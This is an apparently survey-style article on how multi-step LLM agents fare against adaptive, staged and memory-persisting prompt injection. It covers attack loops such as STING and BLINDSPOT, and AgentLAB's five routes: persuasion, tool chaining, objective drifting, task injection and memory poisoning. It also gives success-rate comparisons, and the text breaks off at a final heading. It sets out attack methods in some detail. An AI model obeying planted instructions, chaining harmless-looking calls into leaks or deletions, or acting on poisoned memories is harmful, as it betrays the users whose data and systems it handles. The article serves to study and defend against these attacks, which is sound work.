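# Robustness of multi-step LLM agents to adversarial inputs that change during an episode

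## What an agent episode is and how an attack can change within it

An LLM agent is a program that lets a large language model (LLM) act on files, mailboxes, websites and other software. The model writes a request to use a tool, such as a file search. The program carries out the request and returns the result as text, which the model reads before writing its next request. People use such agents to sort email, book travel, edit code and make payments. Much of what an agent reads comes from strangers, who can plant instructions in it. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) named this attack indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. An agent is robust to the extent that it keeps to its user's task and the rules it works under when given hostile material. Staying robust is harder when that material changes while the agent is working.

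### The agent loop

The usual agent design comes from *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao et al., 2022), in which a language model alternates between written reasoning, actions and observations. An observation is whatever the environment sends back after an action. Reasoning adds to the text the model works from but changes nothing outside the model. *ReAct* writes that text, the context, as c_t = (o₁, a₁, …, o_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, o_t), and the model picks its next action based on c_t. So a sentence the agent read at the second step is still among its inputs at the ninth.

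Take an office assistant with access to a company's shared files and to one employee's email. The employee asks it to summarise the quarterly sales report and send the summary to the regional managers. The work might go like this:

| Step | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a₁: search the shared files for the report | o₁: a list of matching files |
| 2 | a₂: open the report | o₂: its text, with comments from colleagues and suppliers |
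| 3 | a₃: search the mailbox for messages about the report | o₃: a thread that includes mail from outside the company |
| 4 | a₄: email the summary to the managers | o₄: a confirmation from the mail server |

The whole run is the sequence ⟨p, a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, a₃, o₃, a₄, o₄, r⟩, where p is the employee's prompt and r is the assistant's final response. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) uses this form, with one prompt, as many pairs of action and observation as the agent chooses, and one final response. If the employee writes again, the sequence continues with another prompt.

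Each row of the table is a step, one cycle in which the agent reasons, acts and reads the result. A turn is one user message and the agent's reply, so the example has four steps but only one turn. The episode is the complete run, from the first instruction until the task ends or the agent reaches the step limit, and the trajectory is the full record of that run. An attempt is one try by an attacker against a fresh session with no memory of earlier tries. The literature does not use consistent terms for these units. For example, "round" means an attempt in the benchmark *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) but a turn in *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024), a study of escalating conversations.

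### Where the attacker stands

*AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines two attacker positions by the entries of the sequence that each attacker may replace. A malicious user replaces prompts. In the office example, this is a dishonest employee who wants the customer records behind the sales figures and who controls p and every later message, but none of the files. An attacker in the environment replaces observations, while p remains the request of an honest employee. For example, a supplier with permission to comment on the report can alter o₂, and anyone who knows the employee's address can add something to o₃.

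An attacker in either position does not write the agent's actions or response, but tries to influence them through the observations on which each action depends. *LivePI* (2026) lists the channels through which outside text can arrive: email, group chats, local files, web pages, replies from other software, code repositories and executable programs. It also divides the context into the agent's own messages and actions and the environment's observations. An attack that arrives in an observation can soon affect both parts, because once the assistant has acted on a hostile comment, that action becomes part of its own history and later steps build on it.

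Whether a sentence is an attack depends on what the user asked for. In *The Devil is in the Context*, Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) describe a document containing an instruction to send the finished report to a certain address. That instruction is just text to be summarized if the user wanted a summary, but it is a legitimate command if the user told the agent to carry out the document's instructions.

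### Four kinds of changing attack

Papers use "multi-turn", "adaptive" and "long-horizon" for attacks that have little in common except that something changes. The attacks differ in when the change happens, what the attacker can see, and how much the agent retains.

In a **staged attack**, the attacker writes every input before the episode starts, and the agent meets them one after another. For example, an attacker leaves a comment in the sales report saying that the figures make sense only alongside a supplier's note. The attacker also emails the employee the note, with a request for the customer list. Both texts look like routine office communication. The attacker sees nothing while the assistant works, but both texts are in the assistant's context when it decides whether to send the list. A malicious user can also stage an attack by sending a fixed script of messages regardless of the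 replies.

Chang and colleagues classify injections by the number of complementary inputs the attacker supplies, regardless of how many steps the agent then takes. One comment that sets off six tool calls is therefore a single fixed injection. An instruction that takes effect only if the employee later asks the assistant to pay an invoice is also fixed, though it may look like a reaction to events, because the attacker wrote the condition beforehand. The agent's behaviour can also change during an episode while the attacker's input stays the same. *AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026), a collection of synthetic agent trajectories with a label on every step, includes a pattern in which the agent reads the injected text, continues the user's task for at least one step, and only then does something for the attacker.

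An **adaptive attack** within one episode needs an attacker who watches. The dishonest employee begins with the legitimate request for a summary, then asks for the customer-level records. If the assistant refuses, the employee claims that a manager approved the request last week. If it asks where to send the file, the employee names an outside address and mentions a deadline. Asif, Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *BLINDSPOT*, use a scenario much like this one and state the rule by which their simulated attacker writes:

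u_t ~ π_U( · | h_{t−1}, a, q_t)

A language model, π_U, writes the next message u_t based on the history so far (h_{t−1}), the type of attack (a) and the stage the attack has reached (q_t). The goal stays the same throughout but the framing changes, so two runs of one attack can take different paths. The assistant also retains the entire exchange. The attacker can therefore build on the assistant's earlier concessions, but a careful assistant could treat the attacker's earlier suspicious requests as a reason to distrust the next one.

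Adapting is harder for an attacker who works through the environment. A supplier who has commented on a file, for example, does not normally see the assistant's tool calls. Benchmarks often let the attacker see them anyway. Jiang and colleagues let the attacker observe the agent's actions and responses in both positions, and in one setting the agent's private reasoning too. Outside a benchmark, the attacker needs some channel back from the agent. In 2023, Greshake and colleagues built one in a test application, where a compromised model fetched new instructions from the attacker's server before it answered the user. In the office, an outside correspondent has such a channel as soon as the assistant replies to an email.

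In a **search over many attempts**, the attacker learns between episodes. The attacker gives a doctored sales report to a fresh session, logs the outcome, then rewrites the report using the log and tries it in a new session. The assistant starts each session with no memory of earlier attempts. Jain and colleagues tested this approach with three leading models, each serving as both attacker and defender across 21 scenarios. The first attempt succeeded in 0 to 1% of contests, depending on the defending model. Within fifteen attempts, the success rate rose to between 7.9 and 16.8%.

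Those numbers do not apply to an attack inside one episode. In a follow-up on three scenarios, Jain and colleagues let the defender keep the earlier dialogue, and the attacker's successes fell from 31 of 54 contests to 17 of 54. The sample is small, but it suggests that a search succeeds in large part because the agent does not remember earlier sessions. The defending models also ran no tools in these tests; they only produced text that a program then checked.

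A search can also finish before the real attack begins. In *Divide and Inject* (2026), the attacker repeatedly queries a copy of the target while composing the text, then places the finished version where the victim's agent will find it. Papers call this adaptive, which is true of how the text is composed, but the text stays fixed during the episode that follows.

**Content that persists in memory** can affect later episodes. Many agents store facts and preferences between sessions. Suppose the report contains a line, written to look like one of the employee's habits, saying that copies of sales summaries go to a certain outside address. The assistant writes the summary normally, and the memory system saves the line. A month later the employee asks for another summary, the system retrieves the supposed habit, and the assistant acts on it, even though the doctored report is no longer in its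 context. Yang and colleagues describe this process with two operations, an update and a retrieval. After session t, the memory becomes M_t = U(M_{t−1}, τ_t), where τ_t is the session's trajectory and U is whatever extracting, merging or rewriting the system does. Before each session, the system uses its retrieval method ρ to find the stored items c_t = ρ(M_{t−1}, x_t) for the new prompt x_t, and adds them to the model's context. The attacker acts once and sees nothing afterwards. U may change the wording of the injected line, but the attacker doesn't control that change.

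Outside text seems to get into some stores more easily than others. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) describes texts that led ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to save invented memories about their users. *Bad Memory* (2026), a study of two agent systems and four models, found that outside text rarely made an agent overwrite its own trusted files. But a hostile instruction already in those files could steer the agent and persist across sessions.

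### Attack success rate

The standard measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacked episodes in which the attacker reaches the goal within the horizon. The horizon is the largest number of turns or steps that the evaluation allows. For N attacked episodes and horizon H,

ASR(H) = (number of episodes in which the attacker reaches the goal by step H) / N

In the office example, the attacker's goal might be for the customer list to arrive in an outside mailbox. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a widely used test environment for agents, checks such goals with a program that inspects the state of the simulated mailboxes, calendars and accounts. The attack would not count as a success if the assistant promised to send the list but never did. ASR also does not show whether a detector raised an alarm in time, which the evasion rate measures separately.

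ASR depends heavily on what N counts. Suppose twenty attackers each fail four times against fresh sessions and succeed on the fifth. The success rate is 20% per session (20 of 100) but 100% per attacker. Russinovich and colleagues report both kinds of figure for their attack on GPT-4, which they ran ten times on each of 50 forbidden tasks. On average, 56.2% of runs succeeded, and for 98% of the tasks at least one of the ten runs succeeded. *AutoPI* (2026) addresses this by reporting ASR as a function of the attacker's budget.

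The ordinary ASR also misses attacks that take effect later through the agent's memory, because it covers only the session in which the agent reads the hostile text. An office assistant that behaves correctly in that session but leaks every summary for the next year would have an ASR of zero. Yang and colleagues exclude that session and measure the share of runs in which the attacker's goal is achieved in at least one later session and, separately, the share of later tasks on which it is achieved.

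### From planted text to attacks that unfold

The earliest work on indirect prompt injection already included attacks that change. Besides the model that contacted the attacker for instructions, Greshake and colleagues described a small injection that tells the model to fetch a larger one, and showed another that copied itself into an assistant's memory and compromised it again after a reset. These were demonstrations, mostly on mock applications with prepared content, and they produced no success rates.

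The benchmarks that supplied the rates took the simplest case. AgentDojo pairs 97 user tasks with attackers' goals to make 629 test cases, and its attacks write text into marked placeholders before the agent starts. Debenedetti and colleagues built the environment so that others could add stronger attacks. They included what they call an adaptive attack, which picks the best of four ready-made injections for each case. By the distinctions above, that is a small search over attempts. They also described a case that AgentDojo did not yet cover, in which a user gives the agent several tasks in a row without clearing its context, and an injected instruction has the agent wait for a task that brings the right tools. Wu and colleagues (2024) also took the simplest case in *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*. They wrote 200 attack tasks by hand for agents that browse the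 web, and reached success rates of up to 67% by altering a single image on the page.

Meanwhile, research on chatbots had turned to attacks that span a conversation. Crescendo, which Russinovich and colleagues published in 2024, is a jailbreak, an attempt to get a model to write something it was trained to refuse. It opens with a harmless question and escalates by referring back to the model's own answers. In a small experiment on the open model LLaMA-2 70B, the model's estimated chance of complying with one borderline request was 36.2% when the request came first and 99.99% when a milder question preceded it. Crescendo also adapts during the conversation. When the model refuses a question, the automated version deletes that question from the model's history and rephrases it, an option that an attacker in the environment lacks. The attack produces only text and doesn't affect anyone's files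 or money.

Research on agents has since combined the planted text from one line of work with the escalation from the other. But most published success rates for indirect injection still come from a fixed set of strings, according to *AutoPI*, and Chang and colleagues found that most of the nine benchmarks they examined covered only a small region of the possible attacks. The newer test suites evaluate whole episodes. *AgentLAB* spreads its attacks over as many as twenty turns. Asif and colleagues label 14 of the 22 attack families in *BLINDSPOT* as staged and 7 as adaptive (some may be both), and only 3 as one-shot; the average interaction lasts 14.7 turns. *Blocking at the Boundary* (2026) addresses staged injection against agents on long tasks. It checks a message or tool call at the last moment before harm, after the agent has fully specified it but before the system carries it out.

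## How an attacker revises its inputs from the agent's responses

To test agents against adaptive attacks, researchers usually automate the attacker. One language model plans the attack, another writes the messages or documents, and a third judges how the agent responded. The program repeats this until the attack succeeds or runs out of turns. The success rate depends on the attacker as well as the agent, and several studies have changed one part of the attacker at a time to see how much it matters.

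### The attack loop

*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) presents STING, an attack program that plays a malicious user. STING first uses a model called the strategist to invent an innocent-looking persona and split a harmful goal into phases. For the dishonest employee in the office example, who wants the customer records behind the sales report, the persona might be an analyst checking regional totals. The phases might be summarising the report, finding the accounts behind the largest total, collecting them in a file and sending the file.

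An attacker model then writes a message for the first phase. Once the agent has replied, a refusal detector classifies the reply as a refusal or not and explains why. If the agent has not refused, a phase-completion checker checks whether it has done what the phase required and explains the result. The attacker model moves on to the next phase if the agent has completed the current one. If the agent has refused or has not completed the phase, the attacker model uses the explanation to write another message for the same phase. After a refusal, for example, it needs a new justification, while after a misunderstanding it may only need to make the request clearer. The attack succeeds when the agent completes the last phase. STING allows ten turns per plan, and if a plan fails, the strategist writes a new one, up to ten plans in all.

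The attack depends on the judges' decisions, so their mistakes can misdirect it. In a sample checked by human annotators, the refusal detector was right 98% of the time when it reported a refusal, and it caught 93% of refusals. The figures for the phase-completion checker were 99% and 94%.

But an agent can satisfy a phase without calling a tool, because some models answer from their own knowledge. This may explain an odd result from Talokar and colleagues, who ran STING on AgentHarm, a set of harmful agent tasks whose graders check which tools the agent called and how. Giving the attacker the names of the relevant tools raised the AgentHarm score by 8.5% on average across five models. Yet the attack success rate, which depends on STING's own judges, fell for two of them. For GPT-5.1 it fell from 49.8% to 38.6%, with a margin of about ten points on each figure.

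Jiang and colleagues use a similar loop in AgentLAB. For some attacks they add a verifier that runs the planned tool calls in the test environment to check that they work before the attacker tries to get the agent to make them. The attacker is an open model with its safety constraints removed. When an attack stalls, the attacker revises its text using TextGrad, a method in which a language model criticises a text and then rewrites it in response.

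The same loop can produce observations for the agent to read instead of user messages. The user's task and the attacker's goal may then be unrelated, so the planner looks for intermediate actions that connect them. If the user wants a calendar entry and the attacker wants an email sent, a mailbox search can be the intermediate step.

Jiang and colleagues also varied how much the attacker could revise its inputs and how many turns it had. Increasing either one helped the attacker, but adding turns had the larger effect. This does not show that spreading an attack over more turns matters more than adapting it, because each extra turn also gives the attacker another response from the agent to learn from.

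In BLINDSPOT, the benchmark by Asif and colleagues, attacks that escalate through conversation typically pass through four stages. The attacker establishes a legitimate-looking context, escalates, asks for the prohibited action, and persists if the agent refuses. In the sampling rule given earlier, q_t is one of these stages. The attack family a supplies a template with the goal and instructions for each stage. The program fills in the agent's last reply and the number of refusals so far, both taken from the history h_{t−1}. After a refusal, it also adds an alternative framing. The model then writes one new message, and the process repeats.

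Because the model samples each message, one run is a poor guide to what the attack can do. Asif and colleagues ran every combination of scenario and attack family ten times. The share of combinations in which GPT-4o failed at least once rose from 23% after one run to 51% after ten. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the most robust model they tested, it rose from 3% to 11%.

### Hiding the agent's replies from the attacker

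An attack that runs for many turns might succeed through repetition alone. To test whether reading the agent's replies helps, Asif and colleagues compared their attacker with a version that could not see the agent's previous response.

BLINDSPOT has 22 attack families and 35 scenarios across seven domains, including finance, customer service and software operations. Each scenario specifies files or accounts, the tools the agent can use, who has permission to do what, and the rules in force. A family runs only in scenarios that support it. For example, an attack that reuses an expired approval needs a scenario in which approvals can expire. The tools change a simulated environment, so a program can check whether the agent really shared a file. Language models judge only what the record doesn't settle, such as whether a refusal was justified, and people review doubtful cases. A grader that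 read only the agent's final response missed 22% of the unsafe completions.

An unsafe completion is an episode in which the agent performs, enables or causes an action that the rules prohibit. Its rate among attacked episodes is BLINDSPOT's version of the attack success rate. The comparison covered 13 models, including these six:

| Agent's model | Attacker cannot see the last reply | Attacker sees the last reply |
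|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1% | 4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5% | 12% |
| GPT-4o | 11% | 22% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 37% | 58% |

The rate rose for all 13 models, by a factor of 1.6 to 4. That consistency is better evidence than any single ratio. The largest increase, for Claude Opus 4.6, was from 1% to 4%. These figures are given in whole percentages with no margins of error, and a handful of episodes could change the ratio a great deal.

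The table also shows that, against Mistral Large 3, an attacker without access to the agent's replies achieved almost two thirds of the full attacker's success rate. Weak agents fail against a plan that ignores their replies, but for most of the stronger agents, at least half of the measured risk appears only when the attacker can respond to those replies.

### Removing the attacker's memory of earlier attempts

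Jain and colleagues ran a comparable test on an attacker that searches over fresh sessions. Each of their 21 scenarios gives the defending model a role, a task and an input that the attacker partly controls. In one, the defender is a conference reviewer who must apply a score threshold. The attacker writes the authors' rebuttal and succeeds if the defender accepts a paper that was below the threshold. In another, the defender is a coding assistant whose context contains a previous user's password. Eleven scenarios involve indirect injection and six involve leaks of private data. The rest cover unsafe output, software supply chains and the extraction of hidden instructions.

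The three models were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each of the nine pairings was run five times on each scenario, for 945 contests in all. The attacker normally sees its earlier inputs, the defender's replies and feedback from the program that checks them.

For the history control, Jain and colleagues removed that record but kept the limit of fifteen attempts. Attackers won 13 of 36 contests with the record and none of 36 without it. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the true success rate without the record could still be almost 10%.

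The control covered only three scenarios, with three contests for each combination of scenario, attacker and defender. As in the rest of the benchmark, the defenders ran no tools. These scenarios may also favour persistence, because Jain and colleagues revised them during development so that successful attacks could emerge over several attempts. Two of the 13 wins are also doubtful, because the defender approved code that the attacker had already repaired.

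The wins also varied widely by model. Claude Opus 4.6 won 11 of its 18 contests as an attacker with memory, while GPT-5.4 won 2 of 18. So a record of past failures seems to help only an attacker that can use it.

It is also unclear which part of the record helps the attacker. An attacker that cannot see its earlier inputs may write nearly the same one fifteen times, so some of the gain could come from avoiding repetition rather than from studying the defender's replies. BLINDSPOT's comparison comes closer to isolating the value of the reply, although it concerns replies within one continuing conversation.

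### Reusing a successful attack

Once an adaptive attacker has found a successful input, another attacker may be able to reuse it without adapting. Jain and colleagues replayed the input sequences from 62 winning contests in their original order, running each sequence three times against each of the three defenders. Every input again went to a fresh session.

The sequences worked in 67% of trials (125 of 186) against the model they had originally succeeded against and in 12% of trials (44 of 372) against the other two. The same text failed against the same model a third of the time, which shows how much the outcome depends on chance. Both figures cover only attacks that had already succeeded once, so they do not estimate how often an average attack would work.

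The results behind the 12% also differ greatly by direction. Sequences that had beaten GPT-5.4 succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in 26 of 36 trials, about as often as sequences that had beaten Gemini itself. Sequences that had beaten Gemini succeeded against GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114 trials. Attacks that beat a harder target may therefore also work against an easier one, but the evidence comes from too few models to be sure.

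Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, found similar limits when testing agents that do run tools. They optimised injected text on the small open model Qwen3-4B, using a method that needs access to the model's weights, and then tried that text on other models. Larger Qwen models followed the injections in roughly 22% to 36% of runs, while GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in less than 2%.

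These results are a problem for benchmarks that store successful attacks and replay them against each new model. A low attack success rate may mean only that the stored attacks were written for a different model. Replay is even less informative about attacks that adapt within a conversation, because their later messages were written in response to replies that the new agent may never give.

### Automated search and trained attackers

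Many automated attackers finish revising their inputs before the real attack begins. Hofer and colleagues tested this approach on 80 pairs from AgentDojo, each made up of a user task and an attacker's goal. An attacker model wrote several versions of an injection, a judge scored the agent's response to each, and the program used the best versions to produce new ones. The final injections succeeded in about 45% of runs against Qwen3-4B and just under 5% against GPT-5.

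Both the feedback and the starting material affect how well a search does. *IterInject* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the two separately. Its program reports to the attacker whether the agent fully carried out, partly carried out, detected or ignored the injected instruction, and describes what the agent did. In 120 cases where the attacker wanted Qwen3.5-27B to take a directly harmful action, a plain instruction never worked. Feedback alone raised the success rate to 18%, a bank of known disguises alone raised it to 24%, and the two together raised it to 67%. Feedback helps an attacker improve an idea, but it seems much less useful when the first idea is poor.

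Other researchers train the attacker model itself, rewarding it when an injection works. *PISmith* (2026) tested eight defences against such an attacker on question answering, document retrieval and long texts. None resisted the attacks while remaining fully useful on ordinary requests. *GPT-Red* (2026) extends this kind of training to agents. The attacker may edit only the part of the input that an outsider could control, such as the text of one website. According to *Agent Against Agent* (2026), GPT-Red needs about as much computing power as the whole reinforcement-learning stage of training a frontier model. That paper proposes a search that needs less computing power and builds its own library of strategies.

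All these methods need some signal that the attack worked. *Learning to Inject* (2026) explains that an outsider can use this signal wherever the injected action leaves a visible trace, such as an email that arrives. Knowing whether the agent also finished the user's task helps in writing attacks that the user will not notice, but outsiders rarely have this second signal. It is realistic mainly for attackers who run their own copy of the agent, or for developers testing their own product.

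### Why a weak attacker makes an agent look robust

An agent's vulnerability is a matter of the worst case. If 𝒜 is the set of attackers it could face, the figure that matters is

V = max ASR(A) over all A in 𝒜

Testing an agent against one attacker, A₀, gives ASR(A₀), which is at most V, apart from sampling error. A high success rate therefore proves that the agent is vulnerable, but a low one may only mean that the attacker was weak.

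In the 945 contests run by Jain and colleagues, each attacker faced the same three defenders, but Claude Opus 4.6 won 53 of its 315 contests, Gemini 2.5 Pro won 38 and GPT-5.4 won 17. As a defender, Claude Opus 4.6 lost 14% of contests when the attacker was also Claude Opus 4.6 and 3% when it was GPT-5.4, so testing it only against GPT-5.4 would have overstated its robustness.

Hofer and colleagues isolated the effect by changing only the attacker model in their search. They optimised some injections for one particular task and others to work across many:

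| Target | Type of injection | Success with GPT-5-mini as attacker | Success with GPT-5 as attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | written for one task | 36.6% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | reusable across tasks | 10.7% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 | written for one task | 2.8% | 4.5% |
| GPT-5 | reusable across tasks | 0.4% | 4.7% |

The stronger attacker's single-task injections were modestly more effective than the weaker attacker's, and its reusable injections, which are harder to write, were far more effective. Testing with only the weaker attacker would have made GPT-5 seem almost immune to reusable injections.

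A capable model can still be a poor attacker if it refuses to attack. At first, about 47% of outcomes with GPT-5-mini as the attacker were refusals or empty injections. New instructions for the attacker and a judge that penalised refusals cut this to about 23%. The attacker also sometimes wrote an injection that warned the target not to trust it. Counting these outcomes as failed attacks overstates the target's robustness, because they result from the attacker's safety training.

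The judge can also weaken an attack by reporting false successes. In the same study, it never missed a real success, but only 52% of the attacks it rated as successful against Qwen3-4B worked, and only 29% of those against GPT-5. Since the search stops when the score is high enough, a false success can end it before the attacker tries better injections.

Talokar and colleagues compared two adaptive attackers, STING and X-Teaming, the second of which was designed to get harmful text out of chatbots. Both had the same tool environment and a limit of five plans. Against Claude Sonnet 4.5, X-Teaming reached an AgentHarm score of 2.2 out of 100, while STING reached 28.0. Making the harmful request just once scored 16.0. Some of the gap between the attackers may be due to planning, because a stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, wrote STING's plans. Still, a tester who had only X-Teaming might have concluded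 that long conversations make agents safer.

One remedy is to use several attackers. Jain and colleagues counted the distinct inputs that succeeded against each of three defenders. Three attackers together found 25, 30 and 53, which is 1.7 to 2.2 times as many as the best single attacker found. But together they also had three times as many contests, and the best attacker might have found as many if it had run for three times as long. The totals are the sums of the three attackers' counts, because two inputs counted as the same only if their texts matched exactly, and no attacker's successful text matched another's.

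The results for individual scenarios give a better reason for pooling. In one scenario, the defender plays a merchant in a game and the attacker tries to get goods for free. GPT-5.4, the weakest attacker overall, won 8 of 15 contests there, while Claude Opus 4.6 won none. These results also need caution, because in a later experiment on the same scenario Claude Opus 4.6 won 10 of 15 contests against Gemini 2.5 Pro, after losing all five in the first experiment.

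Adding attackers helps less if they all use the same technique. *AutoPI* makes this point about attackers rewarded only for success, which have no incentive to look for a second method after finding one that works. Even if such an attacker adapts well, its results don't measure the agent's robustness to methods it never tried.

In *CODEL*, Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026) rewrote 48 AgentDojo attacks by hand so that the agent would take several reasonable steps before doing anything for the attacker. They kept each attack's goal, injection point and target tool the same. Success rates rose against all three defences they tested, in one case from 8% to 54%. Their automated search looks for such attacks by favouring a long delay between the injection and the agent's first deviation from the user's task.

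The attacker's instructions can matter as much as its model or technique. Jain and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6 as an attacker against defenders without memory, and it won 31 of 54 contests when its instructions described the situation correctly. When the instructions wrongly implied that the defender remembered the earlier attempts, it won 2.

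## How an agent's behaviour drifts under a sequence of hostile inputs

An agent's behaviour drifts when its actions move away from the user's task over an episode. Hostile inputs that would do little individually can gradually cause drift, because they accumulate in the agent's context along with its own actions. Agents also drift without being attacked, so a harmful action late in a long episode does not by itself show that an attack worked.

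### Five routes from small inputs to a harmful action

AgentLAB, the benchmark by Jiang and colleagues, includes five types of attack. A malicious user can persuade the agent gradually or lead it through a chain of tool calls. An attacker in the environment can shift the agent's objective, add a second task to the user's, or plant false memories.

In gradual persuasion, which AgentLAB calls intent hijacking, the dishonest employee from the office example builds up a justification for wanting the customer records. This justification stays in the assistant's context, along with the assistant's own cooperative replies. The employee wants the same harmful action from the start and never disguises it, but the justification changes until the assistant stops refusing and carries out the action.

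In tool chaining, the employee never asks for the harmful result directly. The employee might have the assistant copy some customer records into a folder of report drafts, and later ask it to share the drafts with an outside consultant. Each request looks like ordinary office work. Earlier requests affect later ones mainly by changing the files, and those changes persist however the assistant interprets the conversation. The harm occurs at the last call and depends on the calls before it.

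In objective drifting, hostile texts change the standard by which an agent carries out an honest user's task, without adding a separate task. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a shopping agent that should choose cheap products. Text in the search results and product descriptions keeps promoting another criterion, such as brand. The agent carries the changed goal forward, and the harmful action is an ordinary purchase of the wrong product.

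Task injection adds the attacker's task to the user's and connects the two with plausible intermediate actions. In one AgentLAB case, a web page gives the agent a reason to look for codes in a mailbox. A message there leads it to the attacker's page, which presents changing a chat workspace's membership as the fix for an error. The agent carries forward what looks like an unfinished part of its job, so the harmful tool call looks like the next step. The agent may also complete the user's task.

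Memory poisoning plants false habits in the agent's memory, such as copying sales summaries to an outside address. AgentLAB hides them in emails, code comments or product descriptions, and the agent later treats them as evidence that the user has already dealt with a risk. In one example, the user asks the agent to post every line of a file publicly. The agent infers from the planted entries that the user keeps private material elsewhere, so it posts a line containing an identity number. The harmful action can therefore occur in an episode whose inputs are all harmless.

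### How the five routes compare in AgentLAB

AgentLAB has 644 test cases in 28 environments. The environments come from four earlier test suites and include simulated offices, banks and an online shop. Each case has a malicious task with a reference sequence of tool calls, and an evaluator checks the agent's calls against that sequence. In the three environment attacks, each case also has a harmless user task. To confirm that the malicious tasks were malicious, Jiang and colleagues checked that GPT-5.1 consistently refused to carry them out.

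They tested agents built on six models. This table gives the attack success rate for each route, in per cent:

| Agent's model | Mean of the five | Tool chaining | Persuasion | Task injection | Objective drifting | Memory poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 81.5 | 96.3 | 78.1 | 93.1 | 92.2 | 48.0 |
| GPT-4o | 78.1 | 94.1 | 74.0 | 79.9 | 79.2 | 63.3 |
| Llama-3.1 | 66.5 | 90.4 | 53.3 | 86.6 | 67.4 | 34.6 |
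| GPT-5.1 | 60.2 | 94.6 | 59.8 | 21.5 | 73.7 | 51.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 53.7 | 95.9 | 46.2 | 43.1 | 15.8 | 67.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.9 | 73.3 | 27.2 | 0.0 | 5.3 | 38.8 |

The mean given here for GPT-5.1 is 60.2, the average of the model's rates for the five routes. Jiang and colleagues print 69.9, which is probably a misprint, since the other five rows agree with their printed means. The correction moves GPT-5.1 from third most vulnerable to fourth, below Llama-3.1.

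The averages also hide differences between the attack routes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted every task injection, as well as a one-shot version of the attack, but tool chaining succeeded against it in 73.3% of cases. Jiang and colleagues suggest that its safety training blocks an openly malicious task but not a series of harmless calls. They did not test that explanation, but it is also consistent with the results for GPT-5.1, which refused the malicious tasks when they appeared whole, yet tool chaining succeeded against it 94.6% of the time. Of the six models, Gemini 3 Flash had the highest attack success rate for memory poisoning and the second lowest for objective drifting, although both attacks plant text in things the agent reads.

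Comparisons between columns need more care than comparisons between rows, because the attacks had different turn limits and malicious tasks. The attacker had up to 7 turns for persuasion, 20 for tool chaining, 15 for objective drifting, 5 for task injection and 12 for memory poisoning. Some of tool chaining's high success may come from its longer limit. Against Qwen-3, successful tool chains took 8.5 turns on average, more than the 7 allowed for persuasion, while successful persuasion took 4.6.

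The turn limit also had a large effect within a single route. The success rate of task injection against GPT-4o reached about 80% at five turns. Against Qwen-3, the weaker agent, it levelled off at about 90% by the third turn, so that agent needed fewer turns of influence.

### Chains of tool calls

*STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) studies tool chains in more detail. In its main example, a user asks an agent to compress an important document, then to delete the original because the archive contains a copy, and then to clear out old archives to save space. Clearing out archives is usually routine, but here it destroys the last copy of the document.

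One program builds multi-step attacks by working backwards from the harm. One model plans a chain of two to six tool calls in which only the last does damage. A second model runs each call in the test environment and repairs any that fail. A third writes a natural user message to lead up to each call except the last. The program then gives the agent under test this conversation as its history, with every call but the last already made. An adaptive attacker has up to three messages to get the agent to make the final call.

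Li and colleagues generated 483 cases in 66 environments and tested eight models. The final call went through in 80.0% of cases after the attacker's first message and 91.2% after the third. The final rate was above 90% for every model except Magistral-Small, which reached 77.8%. Li and colleagues attribute its lower rate to limited ability, since it rarely refused. No model refused more than 3.5% of the time.

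The agent under test did not make the earlier calls, so these rates assume that it would have. That is reasonable for calls that look harmless, but the experiment measures only whether an agent finishes a chain, not whether it can be led through one. The chain was also often unnecessary. On a subset of 390, a single message asking for the same final result succeeded 72.8% of the time, compared with 95.1% for the full attack.

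Telling the agent to consider the whole conversation helped only briefly. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a prompt that required it to weigh harms and benefits before every tool call. The attack success rate on the first message fell from 87.4% to 58.6%, but by the third message it had risen back to 86.7%.

A chain can also cross from one system to another. Lu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *DREAM*, built a library of 1,986 single-step attacks for 349 simulated environments. Some steps gather information, some change the environment to prepare for a later step, and others do the damage. After each successful step, a language model extracts useful items from the agent's response, such as customer numbers or passwords, and adds them to the attacker's record:

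b_{t+1} = b_t ∪ K_{t+1}

Here b_t is the record so far and K_{t+1} is the set of new items. The program favours attacks whose required items are already in the record, and it returns to an earlier point after a failure. It can thus use a customer number obtained from one company's system to complete a request in another. Over the episode, the change is largely in what the attacker knows. The attack may work without changing the agent's objective, as long as the agent gives away a little information at each step.

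Lu and colleagues tested 12 models and found attack success rates from 24% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 83% for Qwen3-235B. These rates are the share of individual attack steps that succeed, so they are not comparable with AgentLAB's, which count whole cases. The study's main finding is that the average severity score rose from about 1.5 for one-step attacks to more than 10 for five-step chains.

The scoring method explains part of that increase. A chain's score is the sum of its steps' scores, with later steps discounted, so longer chains tend to score higher. When a planned five-step chain failed, Lu and colleagues counted it under the length of the longest part that worked, which left only fully successful chains in the five-step group. But five steps worth 1.5 each would total only 7.5, so the later steps must have scored higher than the first ones, which would make sense if the early steps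 gather what the later ones need. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest five-step score of any model, 14.4. Lu and colleagues take this as a sign that capable models do more damage once an attack gets through, but a model that stops most steps probably had few five-step chains to average.

### False information that gives no instructions

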